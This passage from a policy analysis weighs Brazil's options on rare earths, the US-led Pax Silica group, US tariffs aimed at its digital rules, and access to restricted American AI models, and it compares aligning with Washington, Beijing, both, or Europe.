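Companies are making deals before the rules are in place. On 1 December the Australian miner St George announced a binding contract to supply rare earths from Minas Gerais to Phoenix Tailings, an American processor with Pentagon backing. *Governo silencia enquanto EUA ampliam controle sobre terras raras brasileiras* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that the government had made no public comment by the next morning. Queiroz argues that the delay lets foreign groups secure long-term supplies without building any industry in Brazil. An American company has also bid $2.8 billion for Serra Verde, the country's only producing rare earth mine, and opponents have challenged the bid in the Supreme Court. Brazil's reserves are large enough for it to keep some leverage after these deals, but companies are now selling the output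 of the next few years, which the US needs most urgently.

### Pax Silica

The United States has its own group for exchanging resources for technology, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. The group coordinates members' supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Its founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington research institute. One purpose of the group is to reduce dependence on China, as Jewish Insider reported in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

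The group is looser than an alliance. Members sign a non-binding declaration, and the United States then makes a separate agreement with each. Bean calls this arrangement "hub-and-spoke" in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. It lets Washington ask one country for minerals and another for chip factories. Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results after its June summit. The main ones were a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama.

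A separate statement on AI commits its 35 signatories to pro-growth policies over strict AI rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported. When he spoke, the US government's order still kept Fable 5 from everyone. Asked about that order, the State Department said that American technological dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies.

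Neither government has said publicly whether Washington invited Brazil to join Pax Silica. Brazil's absence is easy to explain even if neither side refused. The group aims to reduce reliance on China, while Amorim wants technology from both powers. The United States was also investigating Brazil's trade practices when it launched the group. Signing the AI statement would be hard to reconcile with PL 2338, but signing the main declaration would not necessarily be. The European Union, which has a strict AI law, signed the main declaration soon after adopting measures for its own technological sovereignty, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) explains.

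Joining Pax Silica seems to do little for access to restricted models, since the governments of four members, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador, still lacked it in September. Organisations can also get access without their country being a member, since the *Financial Times* listed Canada, which is outside Pax Silica, among the countries with organisations in Glasswing.

The four countries' experience is weak evidence that membership is worthless. Dinero reported El Salvador's entry only in June, and even the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access. Members might also get better terms on chips or investment. But Brazil should ask for any promise of model access in writing before it signs.

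### How US tariffs bear on digital rules

The United States also uses trade pressure directly against Brazil's digital policy. Its main instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against foreign practices it judges unreasonable or discriminatory.

| Date | US action | Link to digital policy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 50% tariff on Brazilian goods; Section 301 investigation begins | Trump objects to Brazil's treatment of American technology companies |
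| February 2026 | US Supreme Court strikes down the 50% tariff | None; the ruling concerned emergency powers |
| 1 June 2026 | Finding of unfair practices in six areas | Orders against social networks; rules favouring Pix |
| 22 July 2026 | 25% tariff on certain goods takes effect | Based on the June finding |
| 25 November 2026 | Proposal for a 10% tariff on aircraft and new charges on sugar | Brazil calls it pressure over Pix and digital trade |

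In its June finding, the US Trade Representative criticised secret court orders to remove political content and suspend accounts, and the blocking of X and the video site Rumble. It also objected that the Central Bank both regulates and owns Pix. The bank requires institutions with more than 500,000 accounts to offer Pix and display it at least as prominently as rival services. CM Trade Law's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) lists no finding about AI rules. But American officials left open the digital matters of a June 2025 ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court on platforms' liability and restrictions on sending personal data abroad.

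The tariffs make exporters pay for digital policy that others set. Embraer may sell fewer aircraft in the United States if the Central Bank keeps its rules for Pix, and sugar mills might bear the cost if ANPD restricted data transfers to American AI companies. Exporters therefore have a reason to lobby in Brasília against digital rules that do not otherwise affect them, and many deputies have more exporters than AI specialists among their supporters.

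So far the pressure has not visibly changed the rules. The Government of Brazil submitted its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) on 1 July, before the tariff took effect. In November it declared that Brazil would "not yield to this type of threat" and mentioned the World Trade Organization and reciprocal measures, according to Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix*. Greer said that Brazil had made no significant progress in the talks, while Brazil said it was still waiting for terms of reference that Washington had promised in August. The hearing on the new tariffs is on 14 January 2027. The pressure may have had more effect than the record shows, because rules that officials decided not to propose for fear of tariffs would leave no public trace.

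In the tariff dispute with the United States, Brazil's leverage came from products that American buyers could not easily replace. Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026) reported that the July tariff spared coffee, beef and some orange products. American officials had proposed exempting goods that the United States can't produce in sufficient quantity and those whose loss could disrupt its economy.

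Brazil's Congress can reduce the risk by writing AI rules that apply equally to American, Chinese and Brazilian companies, which would make a charge of discrimination harder to sustain. But the trade law also covers "unreasonable" practices, a term broad enough for many complaints, and PL 2338's copyright payments and the proposed digital markets bill would both cost American companies money. Careful drafting can't prevent every objection from Washington, but Brazil can decide which of these laws are worth risking a tariff.

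### Washington, Beijing, both, or a pool of middle powers

Alignment with the United States is attractive because American companies make the best models and the US government can decide who uses them. Folha reported that Anthropic and OpenAI described the foreign participants in their expanded programmes as US allies. The Brookings commentary recommended a limited deal in which the United States would support open-weight models that Brazil could adapt under its own rules, while Brazil would help with energy, data centres and minerals. This would suit Brazil because it could keep the weights even if relations with the United States worsened.

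The main weakness of alignment with the United States is that Brazil would make concessions first and might get no more access than the Latin American members of Pax Silica had in September. Those concessions might include weaker AI rules and less cooperation with China, both of which would be hard to reverse.

China's open-weight models and the computer that Huawei and iFlytek plan for Rio make closer ties with Beijing attractive. China is also ahead in refining, which Brazil wants to learn. Brazil already accepts Chinese infrastructure in other fields. Its telecommunications regulator licensed the company Qianfan to operate up to 324 satellites over the country until 2031, according to *China in Latin America* (2026), a digest by the Council on Foreign Relations in New York.

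But Brazil can download Kimi without an alliance, so closer political ties would add little to the most valuable thing China offers. Those ties would also replace one dependence with another, a danger that Brookings says Brazilian officials recognise. Washington might also punish Brazil for them. The same digest reports that the United States restricted the visas of Chile's telecommunications minister and two other officials for allegedly undermining regional security.

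Dealing with both the United States and China, as Amorim recommends, lets Brazil use each as an alternative to the other. An American mining company may offer more if it expects a Chinese rival to bid. Larissa Wachholz of the Brazilian Centre for International Relations told the Rio conference that investment rules are the same wherever the capital comes from, and that this makes Brazil less exposed to pressure. The policy also lets ministries keep a Chinese AI model as a backup.

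Using both American and Chinese technology works for Brazil only while both powers tolerate it. Washington can make a supplier choose between Chinese components and American customers, and developers may hesitate to give their most dangerous models to a government that runs Chinese equipment. Brazil would then have a wide choice of ordinary systems but still no access to the restricted ones.

Pooling bargaining power with Europe makes most sense for rules. A developer might withdraw a product from Brazil to avoid a costly legal obligation, but it would be much less willing to lose both Brazil and the European Union. At the Rio conference, Henning Speck of the German foreign ministry defined sovereignty as control over one's own infrastructure, services and data, with partners to help manage it, which is close to what Belli and Campos Neto want. The two sides could also share testing and security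 work. However, Europe has no frontier developer to match the American ones, and it has chosen to bargain with Washington as a member of Pax Silica. It might not be willing to risk its own access to help Brazil.

Like Brazil, other Latin American governments lack access to Mythos. A regional security team could examine software that several countries use and meet Anthropic's conditions once on behalf of them all. Politics is the main obstacle. In March 2026 the United States signed an agreement against drug trafficking groups with 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries, but not with Brazil, Mexico or Colombia, according to RANE's *U.S. and Allies Agree on Aggressive Approach Against Latin American Drug Trafficking* (2026). The signatories included all four Latin American members of Pax Silica that Folha named. Drug policy is a different subject, but the same governments would have to decide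 whether to side with Brazil in a dispute with Washington.

Dealing with both powers is the best basis for Brazil's policy at present, because Brazil gets different things from each and neither has offered enough to justify giving up the other. Brazil can still cooperate with Europe on rules. The case for aligning with one power would become stronger if allies began to get access that others could not, and Latin American governments could test this with little effort by applying to Anthropic's programme. If an Argentine and a Brazilian agency with similar security controls both applied and only the Argentine agency was accepted, Brazil would have its first good evidence that alignment brings benefits.
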